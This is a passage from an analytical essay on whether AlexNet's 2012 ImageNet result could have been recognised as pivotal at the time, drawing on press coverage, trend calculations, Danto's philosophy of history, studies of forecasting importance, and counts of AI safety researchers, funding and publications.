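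*Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013), a survey published that May, opens with evidence of deep learning's success. Google, Microsoft, Apple, IBM and Baidu were investing in it. It had contributed to the winning entry for the million-dollar Netflix Prize, won a drug discovery contest and twice reached the front page of *The New York Times* in 2012. The ImageNet contest is not on this opening list. AlexNet appears a few paragraphs later, together with work on speech, as an example of breakthroughs that had cut error rates by 30% to 50%. Yoshua Bengio had good reason to promote AlexNet, since he, like Hinton and LeCun, had kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion, but he still presented it as one success among several.

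Google spent the most in response to AlexNet. By March 2013 it had bought DNNresearch, a company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up hoping that a large technology firm would buy it to hire them. Understanding AI puts the price at $44 million and says that the technology world "immediately recognized the importance of AlexNet".

Google's purchase shows that a well-informed company expected deep learning to be valuable, but it is harder to say how much of the price was for AlexNet. Google already had its own large deep learning project, Hinton's group had helped transform speech recognition, and his students had just won the drug discovery contest. Google was also large enough that better image search and speech recognition alone would have justified the purchase.

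Products took longer. In July 2014, Warden urged developers to design around the limitations of vision technology and start delivering some of what excited researchers (Warden 2014, *how to get computer vision out of the unimpressive valley*). Warden was not a sceptic, having released software that ran a deep network on a phone.

### The front page of *The New York Times*

On 24 November 2012, six weeks after the Florence workshop, *The New York Times* ran a front-page article on deep learning, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012). It reported "startling gains" in computer vision, speech recognition and the search for new drugs, and quoted LeCun as saying that such jumps in accuracy were "very rare indeed". Most of the article was about four results.

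| Result | What Markoff reported |
|---|---|
| Merck's drug discovery contest, October 2012 | Hinton's students won, although they had entered at the last minute and used no specific knowledge of how molecules bind to their targets |
| Recognition of German traffic signs, 2011 | A Swiss program identified 99.46% of the images, compared with 99.22% for the best of 32 people and 98.84% for the average person |
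| Google's image network, summer 2012 | A system running on 16,000 computers was right 15.8% of the time across 20,000 kinds of object, 70% better than its best predecessor |
| Microsoft's demonstration in Tianjin, October 2012 | A program transcribed a lecture as the speaker gave it, then repeated it in Mandarin in an imitation of the speaker's voice |

Markoff's article does not mention AlexNet's victory at ImageNet. He was writing about computer vision, named Hinton's students and described a contest they had won in October 2012, but it was the Merck contest. That contest may have made the better story, because readers care about new drugs and the students had won in a subject they knew nothing about, with relatively little data for a neural network. Markoff had written about ImageNet four days earlier, so the omission does not prove that the newspaper had overlooked the result.

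The article does show that the trend was public. Near the end, Hinton says that the approach "scales beautifully" and that "you just need to keep making it bigger and faster". People now treat this as the lesson of AlexNet, but it was not new even then. When Google presented its image network in the summer of 2012, *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post on the blog Educating Silicon, said that the company had moved well past earlier results "just by throwing more computation at the problem". The post also gives the size of the system as 16,000 processor cores, much smaller than the 16,000 computers Markoff reported.

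Still, a reader in 2012 had reasons to discount Hinton's remark. He was the method's leading advocate, and Markoff had warned that AI had a history of "misplaced enthusiasm", citing researchers in the 1960s who thought a workable AI was ten years away and the start-ups that collapsed in the 1980s. The head of Microsoft's research called the company's own speech software "still far from perfect", since it got one word in seven or eight wrong. Today Hinton's remark stands out more than these warnings, which look like routine caution. Fischhoff's students likewise judged a fact more relevant when it fitted the outcome they had been told.

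The article also matters to anyone searching old records, because AlexNet was not yet the symbol of deep learning. Someone following the trend closely in 2013 might have written about the Merck contest, Google's network or the Tianjin demonstration without mentioning ImageNet. A historian who looks only for reactions to the ImageNet result will count that person as having ignored it.

AlexNet seems to have become the symbol of a turning point by the autumn of 2014. That September, Russakovsky and colleagues called the 2012 contest "a turning point for large-scale object recognition". Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, noted that *The New York Times* was by then covering the ImageNet contest as news in its own right. In October, Bohannon (2014), in *Helping robots see the big picture*, described the 2012 victory to readers of the journal *Science*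 as the moment when the field changed. Some writers still told the story differently. Michael Nielsen's chapter *Recent progress in image recognition* (LibreTexts, about 2015) starts with Google's network.

### How far ahead of the trend AlexNet was

AI Impacts estimated that AlexNet was three, four or six years ahead of its time, based on the best error rates in the first three ImageNet contests: 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012.

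A simple calculation reproduces all three answers. If the improvement from 2010 to 2011 counts as a normal year's progress, dividing the improvement from 2011 to 2012 by it gives the number of normal years' progress made in that one year. Subtracting one accounts for the year that had passed.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Normal year | AlexNet's gain | Normal years | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
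| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Images per error (1 divided by the error rate) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Each row makes a different assumption about how progress normally continues. The first assumes that the error rate falls by 2.4 percentage points every year, which can't go on for long because the rate would reach zero in about 2022. AI Impacts considers the other two more plausible, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% should be harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. The logarithm row assumes that the error rate shrinks by the same proportion each year, which was 8.5% between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by 36%. The last row assumes that the number of images a program classifies per mistake rises by a fixed amount each year. On that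 assumption the error rate falls more and more slowly, so reaching 16.4% would have taken longest.

The contest results cannot show which assumption is right, because all three curves pass exactly through the points for 2010 and 2011 and separate only afterwards. Two points are also too few to estimate how much the best score varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to progress.

The estimate in the last row is sensitive to small changes in the 2011 result. If that year's winner had an error rate of 26.8% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would be about 12 years ahead, above the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a large discontinuity. At 24.8%, it would be about three years ahead. A one-point difference either way is easy to imagine, because only four teams took part in 2011. The winning team, from Xerox, had cut its error rate by 7.8 points since 2010. If Xerox had not entered, the best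 error rate would have been 31.0%, worse than the year before, and there would have been no progress to extrapolate.

The contests also used different categories and images in each of the three years, so some of the change in scores could reflect changes in the test's difficulty. This matters less, because the comparison can also be made on a single test. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 images, and with the error rates for that test (28.2%, 25.7% and 17.0%), the same calculation puts AlexNet about 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years ahead.

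AlexNet later became important because rapid progress continued. The winning error rate fell by another 29% in 2013 and by 43% in 2014, to 6.7%, and the 2014 improvement was proportionally larger than AlexNet's. Someone looking at the results in October 2012 could see a jump, but could not tell until the next two contests whether it was a one-time gain or the start of a faster trend.

### No jump in the size of networks

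AlexNet was large for its time, but its size fit the existing trend. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* compiles the number of adjustable weights in 139 machine learning systems built since 1952. It found no break in the trend in 2011 or 2012 in any field it examined. From 2000 until at least 2016, the size of systems doubled every 18 to 24 months. A follow-up, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), found that vision systems had grown at a fairly constant pace since 1950, while the growth of language models sped up sharply around 2018.

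AlexNet had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as the 60,000 in a network that LeCun described in 1998. That increase over 14 years amounts to a doubling about every 17 months, only slightly faster than the general trend.

From this, Epoch AI suggests that the deep learning revolution came from steady growth, which eventually carried neural networks past their rivals, and not from better algorithms. The evidence for ruling out algorithms is thin. A record of sizes cannot show what made larger networks workable, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the traditional type of artificial neuron, which learns several times more slowly. Epoch AI, which chose systems partly for their later fame, calls its data "biased and noisy" and says they support its conclusion only weakly.

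If Epoch AI is right about the steady growth, that partly supports critics of the AI safety field, because a decades-long trend gave people more time to notice it than a sudden event would have. But people could not have predicted from network size alone when neural networks would overtake other methods, and nobody had a chart of this growth in 2012, since the researchers compiled their data in 2021.

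### What the results showed about general AI

The AI safety field was concerned with machines that might match or exceed people at almost everything, while AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It was far from clear, even to people close to the ImageNet contest, how much AlexNet had to do with such machines.

On 22 October 2012, ten days after the Florence workshop, Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student at Stanford, where the contest's organisers worked, published a blog post called *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, subtitled "we are really, really far away" (Karpathy, 2012). It discusses a photograph of President Obama playfully pressing a foot on a scale while an aide weighs himself (reproduced in Eversberg, 2024, *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*). Karpathy explains that a computer would have to recognise the people, realise that some of them are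 reflections in mirrors, and combine many other pieces of knowledge to see why the scene is funny. He wrote that such examples made him "sad about the outlook for AI". A person could hold this view and still accurately understand what AlexNet had done, since a program can label a photograph "scale" without knowing any of this.

Two years later the gap was still easy to see. Bohannon's article in *Science*, which treats AlexNet as a turning point, opens with a researcher ironically recommending a video as an example of the state of the art in machine vision. In the video, a robot trying to make a sandwich drops the bread on the toaster, and the bread bounces off.

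Comparisons with human ability can make AlexNet look more momentous than it did at the time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19% among five people who tried the ImageNet task. By that standard, AlexNet was the first entrant to beat an untrained person. But AI Impacts tested only these five people, years later, and the best of them had an error rate of 11%. The better of two trained annotators in the organisers' study, published in 2014, had an error rate of 5.1%, which no program matched until 2015. In 2012, the example of superhuman vision that people could read about was the program for traffic signs.

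For someone interested in general AI, the variety of the results was probably more informative than AlexNet's winning margin. Within about two years, closely related methods had set records in recognising speech, photographs and traffic signs, and in predicting which molecules would make effective drugs. The Merck result was especially informative because the students knew so little about the chemistry. Markoff's article reported all of this. The results suggested that one general way of learning could replace specialist knowledge in many fields. A critic of the AI safety field would do better to start from this evidence than from the ImageNet contest.

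Even so, these tasks all involved recognition or prediction, and people could supply examples with the right answers. It was an open question whether the same methods could plan, reason or hold a conversation. Markoff wrote that deep learning offered the promise of machines that converse, drive cars and work in factories, and that might replace human workers. His forecast was about jobs and products, and the article doesn't mention machines escaping human control.

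Arguments that run directly from AlexNet to human-level AI appeared later. In *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, Shakirov (2016) notes that less than three years passed between AlexNet's victory and the first networks to surpass people at the ImageNet task. Shakirov expects a similar gap between early conversational networks and human-level reasoning, and gives a reasonably high probability of human-level AI within five to ten years. This argument depends on progress in reasoning being as fast as it had been in image recognition. It also relies on ImageNet results from 2013 to 2015, so nobody could have made it in October 2012.

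## How well people can tell at the time which events will matter

Some vision researchers saw AlexNet as a turning point as soon as they heard the result, and others doubted it. Whether people who were worried about AI risk should have sided with the enthusiasts depends partly on how reliable such early judgements usually are. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that observers cannot make one kind of judgement about an event's importance at the time, however much they know.

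### Danto's ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an ideal chronicler, who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down. Even this chronicler's record would lack much of what historians write. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have written it in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto called such statements narrative sentences. Van den Akker (2025), in *Knowledge and Narrative*, explains that they refer to two events at different times, describe only the earlier one, and cannot be true until both have happened.

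"AlexNet began the deep learning era" is a narrative sentence because it describes AlexNet by what came later. A chronicler recording events as they happened in October 2012 could have written down the error rates and the private opinion of everyone at the Florence workshop, but not that AlexNet had begun an era that had yet to happen. The chronicler could also have recorded what people were trying to do. "Jones is planting a rose" can be true even if no rose ever grows, but "Jones is planting a prize-winning rose" could not be recorded until the rose had won a prize.

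Both praise and blame often describe past events in terms of what happened later. "LeCun correctly predicted the rise of deep learning" became true only when deep learning rose. "The Singularity Institute ignored the start of the deep learning era" may also be true, but that doesn't show that anyone there could have known at the time that an era was starting.

Danto's argument rules out certainty but allows informed estimates of probability. Van den Akker uses Danto's own book as an example. An admirer who called it an instant classic in 1965 was making a prediction, and could have cited its warm reception as evidence. By 1985, an admirer could cite that year's new edition as evidence that the prediction had come true. A reader of the ImageNet results in 2012 likewise had evidence that AlexNet might prove important, and could have estimated the probability that it would. Danto's argument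 doesn't limit how high or how accurate that estimate could have been.

*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy paper, argues that Danto's point has negligible practical importance, since everybody already knows that confirming something unsettled has to wait. The paper distinguishes two reasons why people miss an event's significance. Sometimes the significance depends on what happens later. When an animal population splits in two, for example, nobody can tell whether a new species has begun, because that depends on many later generations. In other cases the evidence is already there, but observers lack the idea they need to interpret it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick searched a Welsh valley for fossils and noticed none of the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that a burnt-down house "did not tell its story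 more plainly" than this valley did.

AlexNet's importance depended partly on how neural networks work and partly on what companies later decided. It was arguably already true in 2012 that neural networks would keep improving as they grew, and Hinton was telling reporters that they would. A person who took that idea seriously could have read the ImageNet result differently, as Darwin later read the valley. But companies had not yet decided to spend billions on larger networks, and nobody could have discovered that decision by understanding the 2012 paper better.

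### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) measures how closely people's views of what was important at the time match historians' later judgements. It uses 1,952,029 cables exchanged between the US State Department and its embassies from 1973 to 1979. Most dealt with routine business such as officials' travel plans and embassy receptions. Decades later, the department's historians picked 1,723 of the cables, about one in 1,133, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history of American foreign policy. The archive therefore includes forgotten events as well as famous ones, unlike most lists of AI milestones.

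Risi and colleagues estimated how important each cable had seemed to its sender by giving weights to 22 of the labels that diplomats attached to cables. A "secret" classification or a request for the president's attention raised a cable's score, and a label marking it as administrative lowered the score. This measures foresight only indirectly, because diplomats marked a cable as urgent when somebody had to act on it soon, and they were not asked to predict which cables historians would find important.

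The highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to enter the official history than the lowest-scoring ones. But their chance of about 4% was some 45 times that of the average cable, which was less than 0.1%. Eight of the ten cables with the highest scores concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty. The diplomats could recognise important business, but historians still left out roughly 24 of every 25 cables at the top of the scale.

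Risi and colleagues trained a machine learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978 to stand in for Danto's chronicler. The model used all the labels and the text of each cable, which they summarised as a mixture of up to 500 topics. They then had it predict which of the 321,654 cables from 1979 the historians had chosen. The official history includes 168 of them.

Judging such predictions requires both precision, the share of picks that are right, and recall, the share of important cables that are picked. Picking every cable would give perfect recall but very low precision, while picking only the most promising cable might do the reverse. To balance the two, Risi and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

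| Cables from 1979 | Score for importance at the time | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Picked, and in the official history | 17 | 27 |
| Picked, but not in the official history | 753 | 173 |
| In the official history, but not picked | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 17/770 = 2.2% | 27/200 = 13.5% |
| Recall | 17/168 = 10.1% | 27/168 = 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Picking cables at random would give a precision of 0.05%, so the score did about 40 times better than chance and the model about 260 times better. Most of the picks from each were still wrong, and each missed more than four-fifths of the cables that historians chose. Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the study, said in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) that the many false alarms reflect "a kind of narcissism of the present".

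The score and the model also found different cables, with only three of the score's 17 correct picks among the model's 27. The score's worst false alarms were mostly secret messages, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model gave more weight to subject matter, and ranked a cable about Saddam Hussein's grip on power in the top 0.03% although its sender had not marked it as urgent. But it gave a very low rank to an unclassified administrative cable about a policy against hiring gay people. Historians included that cable because they now see it as part of the history of gay rights. Much of that history had yet to happen in 1979, which makes this example close to Danto's point.

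The model's precision of 13.5% could overstate what a well-informed person could have achieved, because the model was trained on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978, which they made decades later with information that nobody had in 1979. It could also be an underestimate, since the model used little more than each cable's labels and words, and a thoughtful diplomat might have done better.

It is also harsh because a pick counted as a mistake even if historians had chosen another cable on the same subject. Historians choose one or two cables to represent a negotiation that may have produced dozens. Risi and colleagues read the model's 173 false alarms and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct picks. If those 83 count as correct, precision rises to 110 out of 200, or 55%. The model was much better at picking important subjects than at picking the documents historians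 would choose to represent them.

### Why trivial events lower precision

Precision depends on how many trivial events there are as well as on the skill of the person judging them. Suppose that someone recognises a share *r* of important events and wrongly picks a share *f* of trivial ones, and that there are *k* trivial events for every important one. For each important event, that person makes *r* correct picks and *fk* wrong ones on average, so

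precision = *r* / (*r* + *fk*).

A skilled judge might recognise 80% of important events and mistake only 5% of trivial ones for important. If the two kinds are equally common, 94% of the events this judge picks as important are important. With 50 trivial events for each important one the figure falls to 24%, with 100 it is 14%, and at the cables' ratio of 1,132 to one it is 1.4%. The judge's skill hasn't changed, but with so many trivial events, the 5% mistaken for important far outnumber the important events the judge recognises.

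Risi and colleagues saw this decline when they varied the ratio of unchosen to chosen cables. The F1 of the score for importance at the time was 0.86 at one to one, 0.33 at 50 to one, 0.24 at 100 to one and 0.05 with the whole archive.

In a dispute about AlexNet, precision corresponds to the base rate, or how often events that looked equally striking at the time turned out to matter. Critics of the AI safety field usually talk about recall, because they start from an important event and ask who noticed it. Anyone can raise recall by taking more things seriously, but this lowers precision. According to Scientific American, a version of the model tuned for recall could discard 96% of the cables and still keep 80% of those that historians chose. For a year like 1979, someone would still have to read nearly 13,000 cables to find about 134 historic ones.

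Emily Erikson, a sociologist who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that the official history reflects the subjective judgement of a few historians. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about what matters. Diplomacy is also very different from computer science, where experts regularly judge one another's work before publication.

### Reviewers' scores and later citations

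In 2014, two years after Krizhevsky and colleagues presented AlexNet at NeurIPS, the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested its reviewing. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. A committee choosing at random would have accepted about a quarter of them.

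Seven years later, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) measured the correlation between the reviewers' scores and the logarithm of each paper's citation count. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, but they are easy to count for hundreds of papers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores predicted citations perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not help predict them.

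| Papers | What reviewers scored | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 (not significant) |
| 414 accepted | Potential for major impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence in their own review | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected | Quality | 0.22 |

The second row is the most relevant to AlexNet. Reviewers had to say whether each paper might have a major impact on part of the community or was incremental. Their answers predicted citations only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The two committees also often disagreed about impact, with a correlation of only 0.27 between their answers. Reviewers' confidence predicted citations better, though it was not meant as a forecast. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations.

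They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) draws a more favourable conclusion from the same experiment, that reviewing is noticeably better than chance but has a lot of room for improvement.

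The two readings are compatible. The low figure for quality among accepted papers probably understates what reviewers knew, because the conference chose papers largely on those scores, so nearly all the accepted ones scored well, and small differences between high scores are mostly noise. The figure for rejected papers is also less certain, because Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of 1,264, and the missing ones may have had little influence. Reviewers could tell weak work from strong but gave little help in finding a paper as important as AlexNet among other respectable papers.

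### Papers that science recognised late

Researchers who study neglected papers have long used the word "ignore" loosely. In 1970, Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, began measuring the delayed recognition of scientific papers. *Forsaking your own* (2025), a history of the idea, notes that Garfield used "ignore" to mean failing to foresee a paper's importance. By that definition, a scientist who read a paper carefully but thought it minor ignored it.

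In 2004 the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan named such papers "sleeping beauties". At first, researchers defined them by fixed limits, such as a minimum number of years without attention, and found few. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) instead gave each of 22 million papers a single number, its "beauty coefficient". To calculate it, they draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they subtract the paper's citations from the line's value and divide the result by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient is the sum of these values.

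A paper whose citations climb steadily from zero to 20 a year over ten years has a coefficient of 0. If it instead gets no citations for ten years and then 20, the yearly shortfalls of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 add up to a coefficient of 90. The highest coefficient in the collection is 11,600, for a 1906 paper on adsorption that scientists began citing heavily in 2002.

Ke and colleagues found that delayed recognition is a matter of degree, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Even famous scientists' papers can be recognized late. Citations to a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein and two colleagues, on whether quantum mechanics is complete, began to rise sharply only in 1994. For about 80% of the 1,000 most extreme cases, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. A paper's first readers may judge it correctly for their own purposes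 and still miss a use that another field will find decades later.

However, reading every neglected paper to find a sleeping beauty would be a poor strategy, because most papers that are still uncited after many years stay uncited. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that among papers with hardly any citations, the chance of awakening drops rapidly the longer they have slept.

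Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Crystal*, used language models to rank the works that a paper cites by how much they influenced it. The rankings agreed closely with the Test-of-Time awards of the Association for Computational Linguistics. But the awards and the citing papers both came after the winning papers, so the agreement is little evidence of whether anyone could have picked the winners when they were new.

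### Predicting a paper's impact from its text

Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, trained a neural network to predict how often a paper will be cited, using only its title, abstract and date. For papers from early 2021, its ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking by citations five years later. That is far better than the NeurIPS reviewers managed, but the tasks differ. The network ranked papers from fields with very different citation habits, and could gain a lot from recognising a popular topic. The reviewers' impact scores covered only papers accepted by one conference.

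Hindsight may also have helped the program. It uses a language model to turn each abstract into numbers, and because that model is newer than the 2021 papers, it may have learned from later texts which topics succeeded. A fairer test used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023, on 62,555 papers from early 2024. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with citations two years later. The 5% of papers it ranked highest received 23% of the citations, so it could predict impact to some extent, but most citations went to other papers.

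Li and Jacobson's program did worse, at 0.47, when predicting PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from influential papers. They explain that a paper's PageRank depends on who cites the papers that cite it, and so on through research that nobody has yet done. This fits Danto's argument well, since a measure of importance is harder to predict the more it depends on later events.

*Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) describes a similar exercise with 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015. Language models rated each paper's likely technological impact, and their ratings were better than chance at identifying the papers that patents later cited. But the models were built long after those patents and could have learned about the technologies in training, so they may already have had information about the outcomes,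 as Fischhoff's students did.

### How far these rates apply to AlexNet

None of these figures is the base rate for AlexNet, because a typical cable attracted no special attention and the NeurIPS reviewers had only the paper to judge. AlexNet had won a public contest by a wide margin, experts argued about it from the first day, and within about a year most entrants to the contest had adopted its method. Contests and specialists had filtered out most trivial results. If that filtering left ten unimportant results for each important one, the skilled judge in the earlier calculation would be right about 62% of the time instead of 1.4%. The ratio of ten is only an illustration, since nobody has counted how often results with AlexNet's reception went on to transform AI. A defender of the safety field therefore can't use the 2.2% from the cables to show that AlexNet's importance was unforeseeable,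 especially by the end of 2013.

Risi and colleagues name events that people immediately hailed as historic and still regard that way, including the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall. These examples show that immediate recognition can be right, but not how often it is, because Risi and colleagues chose them for their lasting fame.

The experts who noticed AlexNet were mostly judging its value for image recognition. The AI safety field needed to judge whether neural networks would lead to far more general machines, which depended on many later developments.

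How much a low base rate excuses people for ignoring a result depends on the response critics expected. Suppose one in 50 striking results turns out to matter. A safety institute could reasonably spend an afternoon reading about each of the 50, but it could not rebuild its research programme 50 times.

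## What counts of researchers and money can show

One way to argue that the AI safety field ignored AlexNet is to look at the field's size. On this argument, more people would have joined or funded the field if they had understood what the result meant, so a lack of visible growth after 2012 would suggest that they hadn't.

Testing this requires a data series that counts the same thing in the same way for several years before and after October 2012. The earlier years show how fast the field was already growing and how much it varied from year to year. Only growth beyond that baseline could be a response to AlexNet. The main published series all fail to meet this requirement, for different reasons.

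Counts of researchers and money also miss some kinds of response, such as a change in research topic. An institute that moved its whole staff from decision theory to neural networks in 2013 would have had the same headcount and budget as before.

### Spending since 2014

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. The estimates begin 15 months after the ImageNet contest, so they can't show whether spending rose between 2012 and 2013, or how fast it had been rising before that.

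The figures cover organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machines far more intelligent than people. Two institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), spent nearly all the money in 2014. The figures leave out mainstream computer science that might prove relevant, such as verifying that programs behave correctly, because its relevance is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to find. They would therefore not include a computer scientist who turned to such work because of AlexNet.

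Spending also doesn't consistently track the number of people working on safety. To estimate company spending, AI Impacts guessed how much time researchers gave to safety and counted each full-time researcher as $300,000 a year. A researcher who moved from a low-budget charity job to OpenAI could cost about ten times as much in these figures while doing similar work. Several researchers moved from charities and universities to companies in 2016, so part of that year's growth in spending came from higher salaries.

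Someone could extend the series back to 2010 by using the accounts of the only two institutes it would need to cover. Their accounts for 2010 to 2013 would supply most of the missing baseline, and MIRI's tax returns are public because it is an American charity. The extended series would be more informative about 2012 than any existing estimate.

### Staff numbers projected backwards

The best-known count of people, McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), does seem to reach back far enough, with graphs that run from 2010 to 2025. It measures staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. McAleese listed organisations, noted when each one started, and estimated its current staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The totals for 2025 are about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy.

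For the earlier years in the graphs, however, McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind, which started in 2010 and has 30 technical safety FTEs on the 2025 list, is therefore counted as having 30 in 2010. AI Impacts, writing much closer to the time, put DeepMind's technical safety group at three or four FTEs at the end of 2016, most of whom had only just arrived. A reader who remembered 2015 objected that the total of about 50 for that year was too high and guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed and gave the assumption of constant size as the reason.

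Under this method, the curve can rise only when a new organisation appears. Just four entries on the technical list date from before 2013: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who counts as one FTE. Together they have 51 FTEs in 2012. The next technical group on the list started in 2014, so the total for 2013 is also 51, and it would be the same even if all three organisations had doubled their staff right after the Florence workshop.

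An earlier version of the count, from 2022, was based on the assumption that each organisation began with one FTE and grew steadily to its present size. For the same four entries, that gives about 16 FTEs in 2012 and 18 in 2013. This rise is as artificial as the flat line, because it would appear even if nobody had joined. A critic and a defender could each cite the version that suited them, as proof that the field stood still after AlexNet or that it grew by an eighth, without knowing how many people worked there.

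The choice of method also affects the counts for later years. One commenter pointed out that the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 rose from under 50 in the 2022 version to over 100 in the 2025 version. McAleese attributed the difference to the new assumption and a longer list of organisations.

Even accurate figures could mislead on a linear graph like this. If the technical field had really doubled from 15 people to 30 between 2012 and 2014, the increase would take up about 2.5% of the height of a chart that reaches 604 in 2025. McAleese describes the curve as showing "relatively slow growth from 2010 to 2020", but the growth may look slow partly because of the scale. A logarithmic axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height, would make growth in the early years easier to see.

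Recording people one by one would avoid projecting anything backwards. AI Watch, a database by the programmer Issa Rice, lists individuals and the positions they have held. But Rice began it in October 2017, five years after AlexNet, and says that many start and end dates are missing because they are difficult to find. The database is also missing people who used to work at safety organisations. A historian of AlexNet would want to find someone who joined in 2013 and left in 2015, but such people are the most likely to be absent. The main test for inclusion is public output, so a person who looked into the subject privately would not qualify.

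### What publication counts include

Researchers who count AI safety publications disagree about what to include, and their totals differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, uses one of the broadest definitions. The Observatory trained a program to pick out articles on safety, security and related concerns from a collection of hundreds of millions. The much stricter *TAI safety bibliographic database* covers "transformative AI" and leaves out any paper whose authors would probably have written it even if nobody had worried about such systems.

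Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) falls between the two in breadth. They started with nearly 2,800 candidates, most of them from two indexes of largely peer-reviewed work, and narrowed them to 383 by reading. The largest group of these papers is about making programs robust to noisy data. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts papers accepted at AI conferences. Only Juric, Sandic and Brcic's *AI safety* (2020) covers years well before AlexNet.

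| Count | Years covered | What it found | Baseline before October 2012? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 articles; yearly output up 312% | No |
| *TAI safety bibliographic database* | 2016–2020 | About 360 items from safety organisations | No |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Yearly chart from 2015 | 383 papers; growth since 2016 | No |
| *Whose Safety?* | 2020–2025 | From 34 papers a year to 1,282 | No |
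| Juric and colleagues | 1985–2019 | Significant increase since 2015 | Yes, for a much broader subject |

The gap in coverage is unlikely to close by itself. ETO's *AI safety*, a more recent page from the same project, covers 2019 to 2024, so it starts even further from 2012. The *TAI safety bibliographic database* leaves 2015 and earlier out of its analysis because full coverage took too much work and safety organisations often lack complete records of their own older papers.

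The series with a baseline has a different problem, which is that it covers too broad a range of research to show much about the audience that critics have in mind. Juric and colleagues searched for topics ranging from AI ethics and fairness to reward hacking, in which a program finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The journal with the most technical papers in their results is *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords include "classification" and "decision trees". Few of the people who wrote these papers can have belonged to the handful of groups that made up the AI safety field in 2012.

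Counts of papers on AI ethics show why a baseline matters. They rose steadily from 2003 and very quickly from 2010. A historian who compared only 2009 with 2013 might credit AlexNet with the large increase, although the rapid growth began two years before AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

Researchers can also switch from one publication format to another. The *TAI safety bibliographic database* records a fall in technical papers from safety organisations, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, which its compilers could not explain. The fall is much smaller, from 92 to 82, when papers from all other organisations are included. Web posts, which the compilers collected less systematically, rose from 125 to 161. Whether the field appears to have shrunk or grown that year therefore depends on which publications are counted.

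The same difficulty is probably worse for 2012 and 2013, when much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say their review does not cover. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) notes that alignment researchers share ideas across different media, and finds that the field is growing quickly. But the Alignment Forum, one of the field's main outlets, opened only in 2018, so some of the growth may be writing that would earlier have appeared elsewhere or stayed in private documents.

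### From a change of mind to a recorded response

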